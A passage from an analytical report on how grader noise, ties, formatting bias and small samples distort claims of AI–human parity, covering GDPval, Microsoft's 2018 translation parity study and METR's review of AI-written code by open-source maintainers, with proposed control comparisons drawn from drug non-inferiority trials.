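| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 82 | 76 | 79 |
| Best model on the ICLR poster | 74 | 87 | 80 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 101 | 89 | 92 |

(All corrected values are own arithmetic, in percent. They treat each reported rate as a plain win rate and assume that the 2025 graders' noise still applies. The last column uses the value fitted to the five AIs of 2025.)

These are estimates of task share. The reported rates can be used without this correction to estimate how often a single expert would find the AI's work at least as good.

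The 101 percent for GPT-5.4 is impossible. With a constant flip rate of 17.8 percent, grading mistakes would limit even an AI that was better on every task to an expected score of 82.2 percent.

Patwardhan and colleagues count the lack of an upper limit as one of GDPval's advantages, because once models overtake professionals, evaluators can replace the human deliverables with those of a stronger AI. That would work, but grader noise means they would need to switch sooner than they would expect from the scores. An AI that is better than the professionals on 95 percent of tasks would score 79 percent, and one that is better on every task would score 82 percent (own arithmetic). A 3-point difference is hard to tell from luck.

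Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* reports that the standard version outscored the Pro version, which OpenAI reserves for its most expensive subscriptions. The Pro version may really be worse at office work, but if both versions were near the ceiling, their order would be largely due to chance.

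### What a score above the ceiling would refute

GPT-5.4 exceeded the ceiling by less than a point. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks as before, the standard error could be as high as 2.5 points (own arithmetic), so an AI with an expected score of 82 could easily have scored 83.

Even if a much larger sample confirmed the 83.0 percent, that would not show that the graders had stopped making mistakes. Chance agreement for an AI with an 83 percent win rate is 71.8 percent, which is higher than the 2025 agreement rate of 70.8 percent. So if there were no ties, the 2025 rate could not apply to GPT-5.4. The agreement rate was also below chance for GPT-4o, at the other end of the scale, where the corrected score was −8 percent.

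The experts could agree more often without being any more careful than in 2025. In the quality-gap calculation, graders as noisy as those in 2025 would agree on about 82 percent of comparisons involving an AI with an 83 percent win rate (own arithmetic, with r = 0.61).

A confirmed breach of the ceiling could also mean that graders favour the AI. The ceiling depends only on how often graders deny the AI a win it deserves. If they did so 10 percent of the time, the ceiling would be 90 percent, no matter how many undeserved wins they gave it.

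Shared mistakes, however, would put the true flip rate above 17.8 percent and the ceiling below 82 percent, which would make the breach harder to explain.

The simplest explanation is that 83.0 percent includes ties, which the ceiling assumes away.

### Ties change where noise pulls the score

A flip rate of 17.8 percent is equivalent to graders guessing on 35.5 percent of comparisons and getting half of those guesses right by luck. Treating the noise as guessing makes it easy to add ties. Let u be the probability that a verdict is uninformative, meaning unrelated to which deliverable is better. Let t be the probability that an uninformative verdict is a tie, and suppose the rest split evenly between the AI and the human.

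An uninformative verdict then counts toward the AI's win-or-tie rate with probability

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2.

If w is the win-or-tie rate the AI deserves, the rate that evaluators observe is

q = (1 − u)w + u(1 + t)/2.

Grader noise pulls a win-or-tie rate toward (1 + t)/2, where t is the probability that a guessing grader calls a tie. This is 50 percent only if graders never guess a tie. Graders who ignored the deliverables and chose win, tie and loss equally often would rate the AI as matching or beating professionals 67 percent of the time.

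To see how much this matters for GDPval, we need a value for u. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better, so that only guessing graders call ties. Two informed experts always agree. An informed expert and a guessing one get an average credit of one half under GDPval's agreement formula, and two guessing experts get (1 + t²)/2. Overall,

A = 1 − u + u²(1 + t²)/2.

With A at 0.708 and t at one third, u is 36.7 percent (this report's calculation, as are the other figures in this part). An AI with a true win rate of 60 percent would then score 62 percent. Without ties, noise would lower its score to 56 percent. An AI exactly at parity would score 56 percent instead of 50, so the "50% parity line" on the ICLR poster is too low for a rate that counts ties as wins.

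Ties also raise the ceiling to 1 − u(1 − t)/2, which is 88 percent in this example. GPT-5.4's 83.0 percent would then correspond to a true rate of 92 percent. Even if only one guess in 20 were a tie, the ceiling would be just above 83 percent.

For the lower scores, the direction of the correction depends on how often undecided experts call a tie. If they do so a third of the time (t = 1/3), the poster's 74 percent becomes 78 and GPT-5.2's 70.9 becomes 73, so noise still makes both scores too low. If they do so half the time, noise pulls scores toward 75 percent, and the corrected values are 73 and 68. Both AIs would then be somewhat worse than they look, though still well ahead of the professionals.

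How far ahead GPT-5.2 was also depends on how many of its 70.9 percent were ties. It lost the other 29.1 percent of comparisons in any case. For three assumed shares of ties, its score would be:

| Assumed share of ties | Ties count as wins | Ties count as half | Ties count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.9 | 65.9 | 60.9 |
| 20% | 70.9 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| 30% | 70.9 | 55.9 | 40.9 |

(Own arithmetic, in percent. The shares of ties are assumptions, not OpenAI's data.)

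If 30 percent of GPT-5.2's comparisons with professionals were ties, it would have won 41 percent and lost 29 percent, which is a modest lead. One could then truthfully report that it beat them 41 percent of the time, or that it matched or beat them 71 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost if ties made up less than 41.8 percent of its comparisons.

Counting ties as half a win avoids most of this problem. Uninformative verdicts then average 50 percent however often graders declare ties, and an AI at parity also scores 50 percent. OpenAI already scores ties as 0.5 when it calculates agreement, so it could report a headline rate on the same scale without extra work.

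### SemiAnalysis on GDPval's grading

In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis introduced a rival benchmark, GDPx, and called GDPval "woefully inadequate for evaluating today's frontier models". Their main reason was that OpenAI designed GDPval's tasks before AI agents were in real use. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, they also criticised the grading because human experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

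That figure matches OpenAI's own from 2025, so it is probably not a new measurement. Grader noise shrinks the gaps between models, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between them. It is not a good reason to doubt that AIs have passed parity, because random errors can't give an AI more wins than losses if accurate grading would give it more losses than wins. With scores above 70 percent, the errors more likely make the AI's lead look smaller than it is.

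The criticism of the tasks is stronger. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis objects to prompts that give the AI every detail it needs, when much of real work is finding things out. Patwardhan and colleagues had tested this by cutting the prompts to 42 percent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files. Experts then rated GPT-5's work worse. Better grading would not fix this, because an AI can truly outperform experts on well-specified tasks and still do worse than them at the job those tasks came from.

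The best model passes only 12 percent of GDPx, and according to Under30CEO, nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. These results don't contradict GPT-5.4's 83 percent on GDPval, because a pass rate doesn't show how often a professional would succeed at the same tasks. One GDPx finance task places the AI in a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files.

### Noise or a taste for AI formatting

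A systematic preference for the way AIs format their work could put an AI ahead of professionals whose work is as good or better, which noise alone cannot do. Suppose an AI's deliverables are exactly as good as the professionals', but in some comparisons the grader picks the more polished one, which is always the AI's. The AI would score 74 percent if graders did this in 48 percent of comparisons, and 83 percent if they did it in 66 percent (own arithmetic, with no ties).

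Formatting could account for a good part of the models' lead, but it seems unlikely to account for all of it, because the expert graders spend over an hour on each comparison and justify their choices in writing.

Formatting affects GDPval scores. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. Some of the gain may not have come from formatting, because the prompt also asked for correctness checks, and the researchers had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

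Graders can reasonably prefer a PDF without black squares, since a client would too, and experts in GDPval may legitimately weigh style and layout along with accuracy. The preference becomes a bias when polish hides a fault that would have changed the verdict. Suppose an investment memo has elegant charts and a wrong growth rate. A grader who notices the wrong rate and still prefers the memo has made a judgement about what matters. But if the grader never checked the rate because the charts looked professional, the verdict is a mistake that other graders are likely to make too.

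In the written reasons from the 2025 results, experts mentioned factual errors in only 2 to 3 percent of deliverables from the four AIs that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed. They mentioned broken formatting in 5 percent of GPT-5's deliverables and 8 percent of Grok 4's. Factual errors may have been that rare, or experts may have missed some, since a wrong number is much harder to notice than a broken layout.

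Agreement rates can't settle the matter, because they don't reveal mistakes that graders share. Breaking the scores down by file type doesn't settle it either, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, as Patwardhan and colleagues caution.

To test directly how much of GPT-5.4's lead comes from layout, an editor could put both deliverables into the same template without changing the content, and graders could compare them again. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but deliberately left style and content unchanged. If GPT-5.4's win rate stayed around 83 percent with matched formatting, its lead would not come from layout. A drop to 65 percent would mean that layout explains about 18 points, and OpenAI would have to argue that clients value it that much.

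Such a test matters more as companies train models on presentation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra's slides, spreadsheets and documents "read less like AI" and follow the conventions of each profession more closely. These changes could raise the model's score because the work is more useful, because graders who dislike AI writing no longer recognise it, or because errors are harder to spot in a document that looks right.

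## Machine translation in 2018: parity declared because no difference was found

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. Within months, two other groups regraded the same translations and found the human ones better. The systems are too old to show how well machines translate today, but because Microsoft released its data, we can trace which changes in the grading changed the result and how much of the change came from reducing noise.

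### How Microsoft tested for parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, considered two definitions of parity. Under the first, a machine reaches parity when a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. They used the second, under which parity means that there is no statistically significant difference between the two sets of quality scores. (A difference is statistically significant if equally good translations would rarely produce one that large by chance, usually less than 5 percent of the time.)

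The texts came from the 2017 news task of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. In each grading round, 15 bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. They rated nine versions, six by machines and three by humans. One of the human versions was Google Translate output that people had corrected. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't notice them.

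Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 points and a professional translation ordered for the study averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each. The difference was not significant, so Hassan and colleagues declared parity. They added that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

The results for the corrected Google translation show how much a finding of parity depends on the amount of data. In the second and third grading rounds, with about 600 ratings per version, it scored 1.2 and 1.7 points below the professional translation. Neither gap was significant, so by the study's definition the corrected translation had also reached parity. When the researchers pooled three rounds, the gap was again 1.2 points, but it was now significant, so the translation no longer met that definition.

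The headline scores also came from a single set of sentences, which the workers rated three times. On three other sets, the professional translation beat Microsoft's best system by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these gaps was significant, so each counted as parity. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the sets because doing so might have distorted how they standardised each worker's scores.

### The two reassessments

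Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. The translators compared the output of Microsoft's best system with the professional translation, without knowing which was which, and could call a tie. Four saw the Chinese text and judged which version better expressed its meaning, while four others saw only the English and judged which was better written. They all graded both isolated sentences and whole articles. All the articles were originally written in Chinese.

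| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| English, single sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| English, whole articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

When the translators judged the meaning of single sentences, they had no significant preference, which matches Microsoft's result. In the other three conditions they significantly preferred the human translation.

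*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared expert and non-expert graders. Two professional translators (the experts) and three bilingual researchers in language technology (the non-experts) ranked three translations of each sentence, one by a professional translator, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's. They read the sentences in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one. On text originally written in Chinese, the experts ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's. The non-experts also ranked it first, but its lead over Microsoft's was not significant. The experts agreed with each other more, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.254, compared with 0.130 for the non-experts.

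### Context, source text and reference translation

Some of the Microsoft system's errors couldn't be seen by reading one sentence at a time. One article mentioned a "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in its first sentence, and the system called the same event the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A grader who sees only the second sentence has little reason to object, especially without the Chinese text. In another article, the system gave one app three different names.

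The evidence that context matters is good but weaker than the table suggests. Läubli and colleagues left out the sentence ratings of two of the four translators who judged meaning, because the sentences overlapped with articles those two had also graded. The figures for single sentences therefore come from only the other two translators. On whole articles, this remaining pair preferred the human version by 49 to 36, a shift in the expected direction. The two excluded translators preferred the human version by 98 to 76 even on single sentences, perhaps because they remembered the articles or had different standards.

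The choice of source text mattered at least as much. Only half of the test sentences were originally Chinese. Translators had produced the other half from English articles, so Microsoft's system was turning them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues found that the ratio of different words to total words was 13 percent higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese.

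Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split Microsoft's own ratings by original language:

| Original language | Distinct sentences | Professional translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |

Microsoft's tie therefore averaged a human lead on one half of the text with a machine lead on the other. The same crowd workers scored both halves with the same slider, so grader noise cannot explain the reversal. Each half contains only about 90 sentences, but Toral and colleagues found the same pattern with their own graders, who significantly preferred the human version only for text originally written in Chinese.

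The human translation could also have been better. Toral and colleagues found grammatical mistakes and mistranslations in it and suspected that an inexperienced translator had written it or lightly corrected a machine's output. The human translation of one headline began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while Microsoft's system wrote "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture".

For a joint paper by members of both groups, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation of the originally Chinese articles from another agency. It included a heavy edit for fluent English. Professional translators then compared the versions for meaning, reading whole articles:

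| Comparison | First-named better | Tie | Second-named better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and first human translation | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Machine and second human translation | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Second and first human translation | 27% | 9% | 64% |

On meaning, the machine was significantly worse than the first human translation but not significantly worse than the second. By Microsoft's definition, it had therefore reached parity with one agency's translation but not the other's. The machine also did better against the first translation than the second professional did. Its English was clearly worse than that of both professionals. One of the researchers checked 150 sentences and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's, compared with 81 and 103 of the professionals'.

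### How much noise explains

Random errors in Microsoft's slider ratings largely cancel out in an average of scores, unlike errors in a count of wins, but they still make a real difference harder to detect. If some workers move the slider without reading, the measured difference also shrinks, because those workers give every translation the same score on average.

Less noise is a poor explanation for the shift in translators' judgments of meaning between single sentences and whole articles. Their agreement was practically the same, with a kappa of 0.14 for sentences and 0.13 for articles. Less noise would also have moved the result in the opposite direction. The machine was slightly ahead on single sentences, though the lead was small enough to be chance, and if random errors had been shrinking that lead, removing them would have increased it. When Läubli and colleagues used majority voting,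 which normally reduces noise, the machine was still ahead on single sentences, by 38 percent to 31.

Noise may have played a part when translators judged the English instead. Kappa rose from 0.13 for sentences to 0.32 for articles, and the human version's share of wins, leaving out ties, rose from 62 to 69 percent. If kappa is roughly the square of the factor by which errors shrink a lead, the rise in agreement alone would have increased the human lead over parity from 12 points to 18, and it actually grew to 19 (own arithmetic). The close match may be a coincidence, because Läubli and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to translators using the tie option more consistently.

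The best case for noise is the difference between experts and non-experts. If the non-experts were merely noisier, all the gaps between translations should shrink in about the same proportion. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores, from which the gaps can be calculated (own arithmetic):

| Gap between | Experts | Non-experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and Google | 5.7 | 3.6 | 63% |
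| Microsoft and Google | 4.7 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Human and Microsoft | 1.05 | 0.38 | 37% |

The two gaps to Google shrank by about a third, as expected from noise. The gap between the human translation and Microsoft's shrank by almost two thirds. Noise could account for about half of that reduction. The rest could come from a systematic difference between the groups or from luck, since there were only five graders and the confidence intervals around the scores were about one point wide.

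Toral and colleagues think that non-experts are more lenient because they miss subtle mistakes. That would be a systematic bias, so hiring more non-experts would not remove it. Native language may also have mattered, since all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two experts was a native English speaker. Läubli and colleagues suspect that Chinese speakers judge literal machine translations too favourably.

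Graham and colleagues criticise both reassessments for using few graders who agreed poorly. Those few translators may have had unusual tastes, but random disagreement between them cannot explain why they preferred the human version. The 2019 WMT competition, which showed graders the surrounding text and used only original source articles, gives some independent support for that preference. Läubli and colleagues report that its human translations from English to Czech were rated significantly better than those of a system that had beaten human translations the year before.

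### Why a missing difference does not show parity

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the two translations are equally good. If they don't, the translations may be equally good, or there may be too little data to show a difference. Both cases are parity under Microsoft's definition. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) point out that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the definition does not require.

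Noisy grading makes a test more likely to miss a real difference, and so makes a false finding of "parity" more likely. Suppose an AI's deliverables are better than the professional's on 40 percent of tasks, and evaluators collect one verdict on each of 220 tasks, the number in GDPval's public set. With perfect graders, the usual significance test would miss the AI's deficit 15 percent of the time. If graders instead picked the wrong deliverable 20 percent of the time, the AI's expected win rate would rise to 44 percent and the test would miss the deficit 57 percent of the time (own arithmetic, with no ties and a normal approximation).

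Small samples have the same effect. Graham and colleagues calculate that a typical WMT evaluation with 1,500 sentences has a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two systems when one would score below the other 47 percent of the time. With 55 articles, the number Läubli and colleagues sampled, the chance would be about 8 percent (own arithmetic). A company that wanted to announce parity could therefore improve its chances by hiring fewer and worse graders. If it graded thoroughly, it could be unable to announce parity because of a difference too small for any reader to care about.

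The number of ratings can also make a sample look larger than it is. Graham and colleagues found that Microsoft's headline comparison had at least 1,827 ratings per version but covered only 181 distinct sentences. Excluding quality checks, each version had 1,629 ratings, or nine per sentence.

The reassessments can be misread in the same way. A significant human lead among Toral's experts but not among the non-experts does not show that the groups differ, because a lead can be just above the threshold in one group and just below it in the other. Läubli's contrast between sentences and articles is better supported. Excluding ties, translators judging meaning preferred the human version in 46 percent of sentence comparisons and 58 percent of article comparisons, a significant difference (own arithmetic, treating all ratings as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence).

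### A tolerated margin

Medical researchers who want to show that two treatments are about equally good use a different test. YHEC (2020), a British health economics consultancy, defines an equivalence trial as one that aims to show that the difference between treatments is too small to matter clinically. A non-inferiority trial aims to show only that one treatment is not worse than the other by an amount that matters, called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers need to choose this margin before they see the results.

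The burden of proof is then on whoever claims parity. Evaluators comparing an AI with professionals might decide in advance to accept a win rate as low as 40 percent, which is 10 points below parity. The AI would pass only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate were above 40 percent. A small study produces a wide interval, so the AI would tend to fail.

By this standard, Läubli's "no significant difference" on single sentences is weak evidence of parity. Leaving out ties, the machine won 54 percent of those comparisons, with an interval from 47 to 62 percent. Against the second human translation of whole articles, it won 45 percent, with an interval from 38 to 52 percent (own arithmetic, again treating ratings as independent). That result would fail a 10-point test, even though the machine was not significantly worse than the human.

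Microsoft's headline result might have passed a test with a margin of 2 points on the slider, depending on how much the nine ratings of each sentence overlapped in the information they gave. If all the ratings had been independent, the confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the machine's half-point lead, and the machine would pass. If the repeated ratings added no information, the interval would extend about 4 points on either side, and the machine would fail (own arithmetic, taking the standard deviation of ratings as 20 points, as the standardised scores imply). Even a pass would have been misleading, because half of the text was unusually easy for a machine to translate and the raters saw each sentence out of context.

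Noise can also produce a false pass, even with a margin and a large sample. Suppose an AI is better than the professional on 38 percent of tasks, so it should fail the 10-point test. A flip rate of 20 percent would raise its expected win rate to 42.8 percent, shrinking its deficit from 12 points to 7.2. If it won at that rate on 2,000 tasks, the confidence interval would run from 40.6 to 45.0 percent, and the AI would pass (own arithmetic). Adding more tasks would make the false pass more likely. Graders who tossed a coin would pass almost any AI, because a 50 percent result on 2,000 tasks gives an interval from about 48 to 52 percent.

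To prevent this, evaluators could shrink the margin by the same factor that noise shrinks the deficit, but they would need to know the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a 10-point margin becomes 6 points, so they would need to show that the AI's win rate is above 44 percent.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a good treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so companies test a new drug against the existing one and try to show that it isn't much worse. In these non-inferiority trials, carelessness can help the company, whereas in a placebo trial it would hide the drug's benefit. If patients forget to take either drug, or doctors measure the outcome badly, the two groups look alike.

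The international guideline ICH E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues*, introduced the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Regulators approved the guideline in July 2000 for use in Europe, Japan and the United States (Huitfeldt, 2001). Under ICH E10, the case for assay sensitivity rests on historical evidence that trials of this kind detect the drug's effect, and on proper conduct of the new trial. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) advises companies on when such trials give interpretable results and how to choose the margin.

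Where it is ethical, researchers can test assay sensitivity directly by adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the trial cannot show that the existing drug beats the placebo, it could not have shown that the new drug was worse either, so doctors cannot conclude anything from the lack of a difference between the two drugs.

AI evaluators could do something similar by including comparisons meant to test the graders. The two controls below are this report's own application of the regulators' idea, though the translation studies contained rough versions of both.

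### Pairs of human deliverables

In the first control, a second professional does the same task, and graders compare the two professionals' deliverables blind. These comparisons are mixed in with the AI comparisons so that the graders don't know which kind they are judging.

An AI reaches parity when it wins as often against the benchmark professional as a second professional does. That rate may be lower than the 50 percent evaluators usually assume, because the benchmark professional may be unusually good or may have had more time. In the translation study, the second professional won only 27 percent of comparisons with the first when graders judged meaning. If a second professional scored 40 percent in a GDPval-style test, an AI that also scored 40 percent would be doing as well as that professional, despite being 10 points below 50 percent.

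Human pairs would also show what win rate represents parity when ties count as wins. If graders call a tie in 20 percent of human pairs, and evaluators pick at random which professional takes the AI's place, parity is a win rate of 60 percent.

But comparing professionals' work only with other professionals' work cannot show that graders can recognise better work. If graders split evenly and agree no more often than chance, the professionals may be equally good, or the graders may be guessing.

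### Pairs with a weakened deliverable

The second control settles that question by making one deliverable worse on purpose. For example, an editor changes the growth rate in a professional's investment memo so that the recommendation no longer follows. Because the edited version is known to be worse, the share of graders who prefer it directly measures the flip rate for that fault. This rate includes mistakes that graders share, which agreement rates miss.

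A planted error has to be subtle to show whether graders can catch subtle errors. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk included texts in which they had shuffled most of the words, and their translators marked these as worse 162 times out of 168. The same translators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance on most of the real comparisons. The shuffled texts showed that the translators were reading, but not that they could detect a mistranslated name. Similarly, GPT-4o's score of 12.5 percent in GDPval shows that OpenAI's graders weren't guessing, but not that they would catch a wrong growth rate.

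The planted fault also has to be the right kind. If Microsoft had planted inconsistent names across the sentences of an article, its crowd workers would probably have rated the damaged version as highly as the original, because they saw one sentence at a time. The researchers would then have learned, before announcing parity, that their method could not detect such errors however many ratings they collected.

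Comparing a memo with its own damaged copy makes the fault too easy to find, since everything else is identical. It would be better to compare both versions with a second professional's memo. Suppose the original wins 50 percent of those comparisons and the damaged version 46 percent. The wrong growth rate then costs 4 points. If clients would consider that fault unacceptable, evaluators should not tolerate a deficit of 4 points from an AI. Because the same graders produced both numbers, noise has already shrunk this margin, and there is no need to estimate a flip rate. (This assumes that the AI's own faults are about as hard to spot as the planted one.)

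The same method can test whether good formatting hides errors from graders. An editor could put the wrong growth rate in both a plain and a well-formatted version of the memo. If the error lowers the plain version's score by 10 points and the well-formatted version's by 2, the formatting is distracting graders from the content, and an AI's high win rate may be partly due to its charts.

These controls would need to run alongside every new AI evaluation, because graders and instructions change. Fifty control pairs with three graders each would add 150 verdicts to the 1,980 that GDPval collects for each AI, an increase of about 8 percent (own arithmetic). That would be enough to expose graders who miss a serious fault half the time, but not to measure a margin of a few points.

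## Reviews that accept or reject work: METR's code study and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval's graders compared two deliverables and picked the better one. A client or software maintainer usually gets only one and decides whether to accept it. Random errors distort these decisions too, but they don't necessarily move the acceptance rate toward 50 percent.

### The accept-or-reject formula

Let w be the share of an AI's deliverables that are truly acceptable. Let s be the probability that a grader accepts an acceptable deliverable, and f the probability that a grader accepts an unacceptable one. The AI then collects sw acceptances that it deserves and f(1 − w) that it doesn't, so the observed acceptance rate is

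p = sw + f(1 − w) = f + (s − f)w.

If graders make both kinds of mistake equally often, s is 1 − e and f is e, and this becomes the win-rate formula. Equal error rates are a natural starting point for a blind comparison, because a careless grader has no reason to favour A over B. But in code review, wrongly accepting a bad change may leave the maintainer to deal with the bug for years, while wrongly rejecting a good one leads to another round of revision. Maintainers in that position will reject when in doubt, which lowers both s and f.

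Suppose half of an AI's deliverables are acceptable. A strict grader accepts 70 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones, while a lenient grader accepts 95 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Each grader misjudges 17.5 percent of all deliverables, but the AI scores 37.5 percent with the strict grader and 62.5 percent with the lenient one (own arithmetic). Unequal error rates move the score toward a point other than 50 percent, as they do in a win rate. Here that point is 14 percent for the strict grader and 86 percent for the lenient one. If graders never accept bad work, the point is zero, and their mistakes can only lower the score.

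The correction is the same formula in reverse:

w = (p − f)/(s − f).

It needs both s and f. Evaluators can estimate s by giving graders work known to be good, and f by giving them work known to be bad.

### Maintainers review AI-written code

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study that measured s but not f. The study concerned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI writes code changes to fix 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether each fix works. The researchers wanted to know how many of the changes that pass would also satisfy the software's maintainers.

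METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged into their official code long ago. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, but concedes that they might have recognised the merged ones or guessed from the style of the code.

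The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human changes, or 68 percent. METR treats this rate as a measure of how noisy the maintainers' decisions were and divides every AI's acceptance rate by it. In the study's example, an AI with an acceptance rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 50. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passed the tests.

The AIs' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the AIs' changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 34 percent after the adjustment (own arithmetic). METR doesn't take this as proof that the AIs couldn't write better code, because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their changes after feedback.

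Noise in accept-or-reject decisions also makes progress look slower. If s is 68 percent and f is zero, an AI that improves by 10 points appears to improve by 6.8 points. In the study, acceptance rates rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores before the adjustment, and 9.6 points more slowly after it. Even the smaller gap is weak evidence, because it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release.

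Another of the study's comparisons probably exaggerates the gap. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each AI completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR describes no adjustment for the human baseline. Without one, and with f at zero, an AI must produce acceptable code 74 percent of the time for maintainers to accept its work half the time (own arithmetic), so the maintainers' figure comes from a harder standard.

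### What dividing by 68 percent assumes

If all 47 human changes were truly acceptable, 68 percent is an estimate of s. Dividing by s gives the truly acceptable share only if f is zero, so that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10 percent of bad changes, an observed 34 percent becomes

w = (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41

instead of 50 percent.

False acceptances have a smaller effect on the study's actual results. The researchers counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, so maintainers could wrongly accept only bad changes that had passed. If they accepted 10 percent of those, the average share of acceptable changes would be 29 percent instead of 34, and the gap between that share and the test scores would be 28 points instead of 24 (own arithmetic). Allowing for false acceptances therefore strengthens the conclusion that the test scores overstate how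 much of the AIs' work is acceptable.

A side check provides a little evidence about f. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged a change valid for only one problem. If that change was bad, f would be around 4 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for 1 in 27 extends to 19 percent (own arithmetic), and the researchers had not chosen the changes at random. Code that fails the tests is probably also easier to reject than bad code that passes. The maintainers also knew that the changes in the main study had passed automated tests, and they could not run their projects' usual checks themselves, which may have made them more trusting. The researchers could have measured f directly by planting a subtle bug in some of the human changes.

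The baseline is also uncertain. With only 47 changes, the 95 percent confidence interval around 68 percent runs from about 55 to 81. An observed 34 percent could therefore correspond to anything from 42 to 62 percent, even with f at zero (own arithmetic). METR states that its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Including it would widen the interval for the 24.2-point gap from roughly 19–30 to 16–33 points. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 40 percent, well below anything the 47 reviews suggest (own arithmetic, treating the reviews as independent). The tests clearly overstate how much of the AIs' code these maintainers would accept, but the published intervals understate the uncertainty about how much.

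It is harder to say whether other maintainers would do the same. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the differences between projects may come from the individual maintainers.

Dividing by 68 percent also assumes that maintainers are as likely to accept an acceptable change from an AI as one from a human. They may not be, because the projects had already reviewed and merged the human changes, so more of those may have been well above the threshold. But even if these assumptions are wrong, an adjusted score of 50 percent means that an AI's change is half as likely to be accepted as a human developer's.

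### Noise or changed standards

The 68 percent measures noise only if maintainers rejected the other 15 human changes by mistake or on a whim. They may instead have applied stricter standards than the projects used when merging those changes.

The maintainers estimated each change's progress toward being mergeable, and the human changes averaged about 90 percent. About 85 percent of the human changes reached at least 80 percent. If all the accepted changes were in that group, about 8 of the 15 rejected ones were too (own arithmetic). METR concludes that the last stretch before acceptance is partly subjective. But a new rule about documentation or naming, which every maintainer who knew it would enforce, would also cause many near misses.

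If standards have changed and maintainers apply the new ones without error, the AI in the example produces acceptable code 34 percent of the time by today's standards, and no correction is needed. If half of the rejections of human changes were due to new standards and half to noise, that figure would be 42 percent (own arithmetic, with f at zero). The adjusted 50 percent could still be right by the old standards, provided the new ones exclude the same proportion of human and AI changes. Using the old standards is reasonable because the AIs were working on old versions of the code, but the adjustment is then no longer a correction for noise.

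Having two maintainers review the same human-written changes would help show whether the rejections come from changed standards or from noise. The maintainers should reject mostly the same changes if standards have changed, and mostly different ones if the rejections are noise. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR randomly split the changes between them. Repeating the exercise with changes that the projects merged last month would also work, since standards would have had little time to change.

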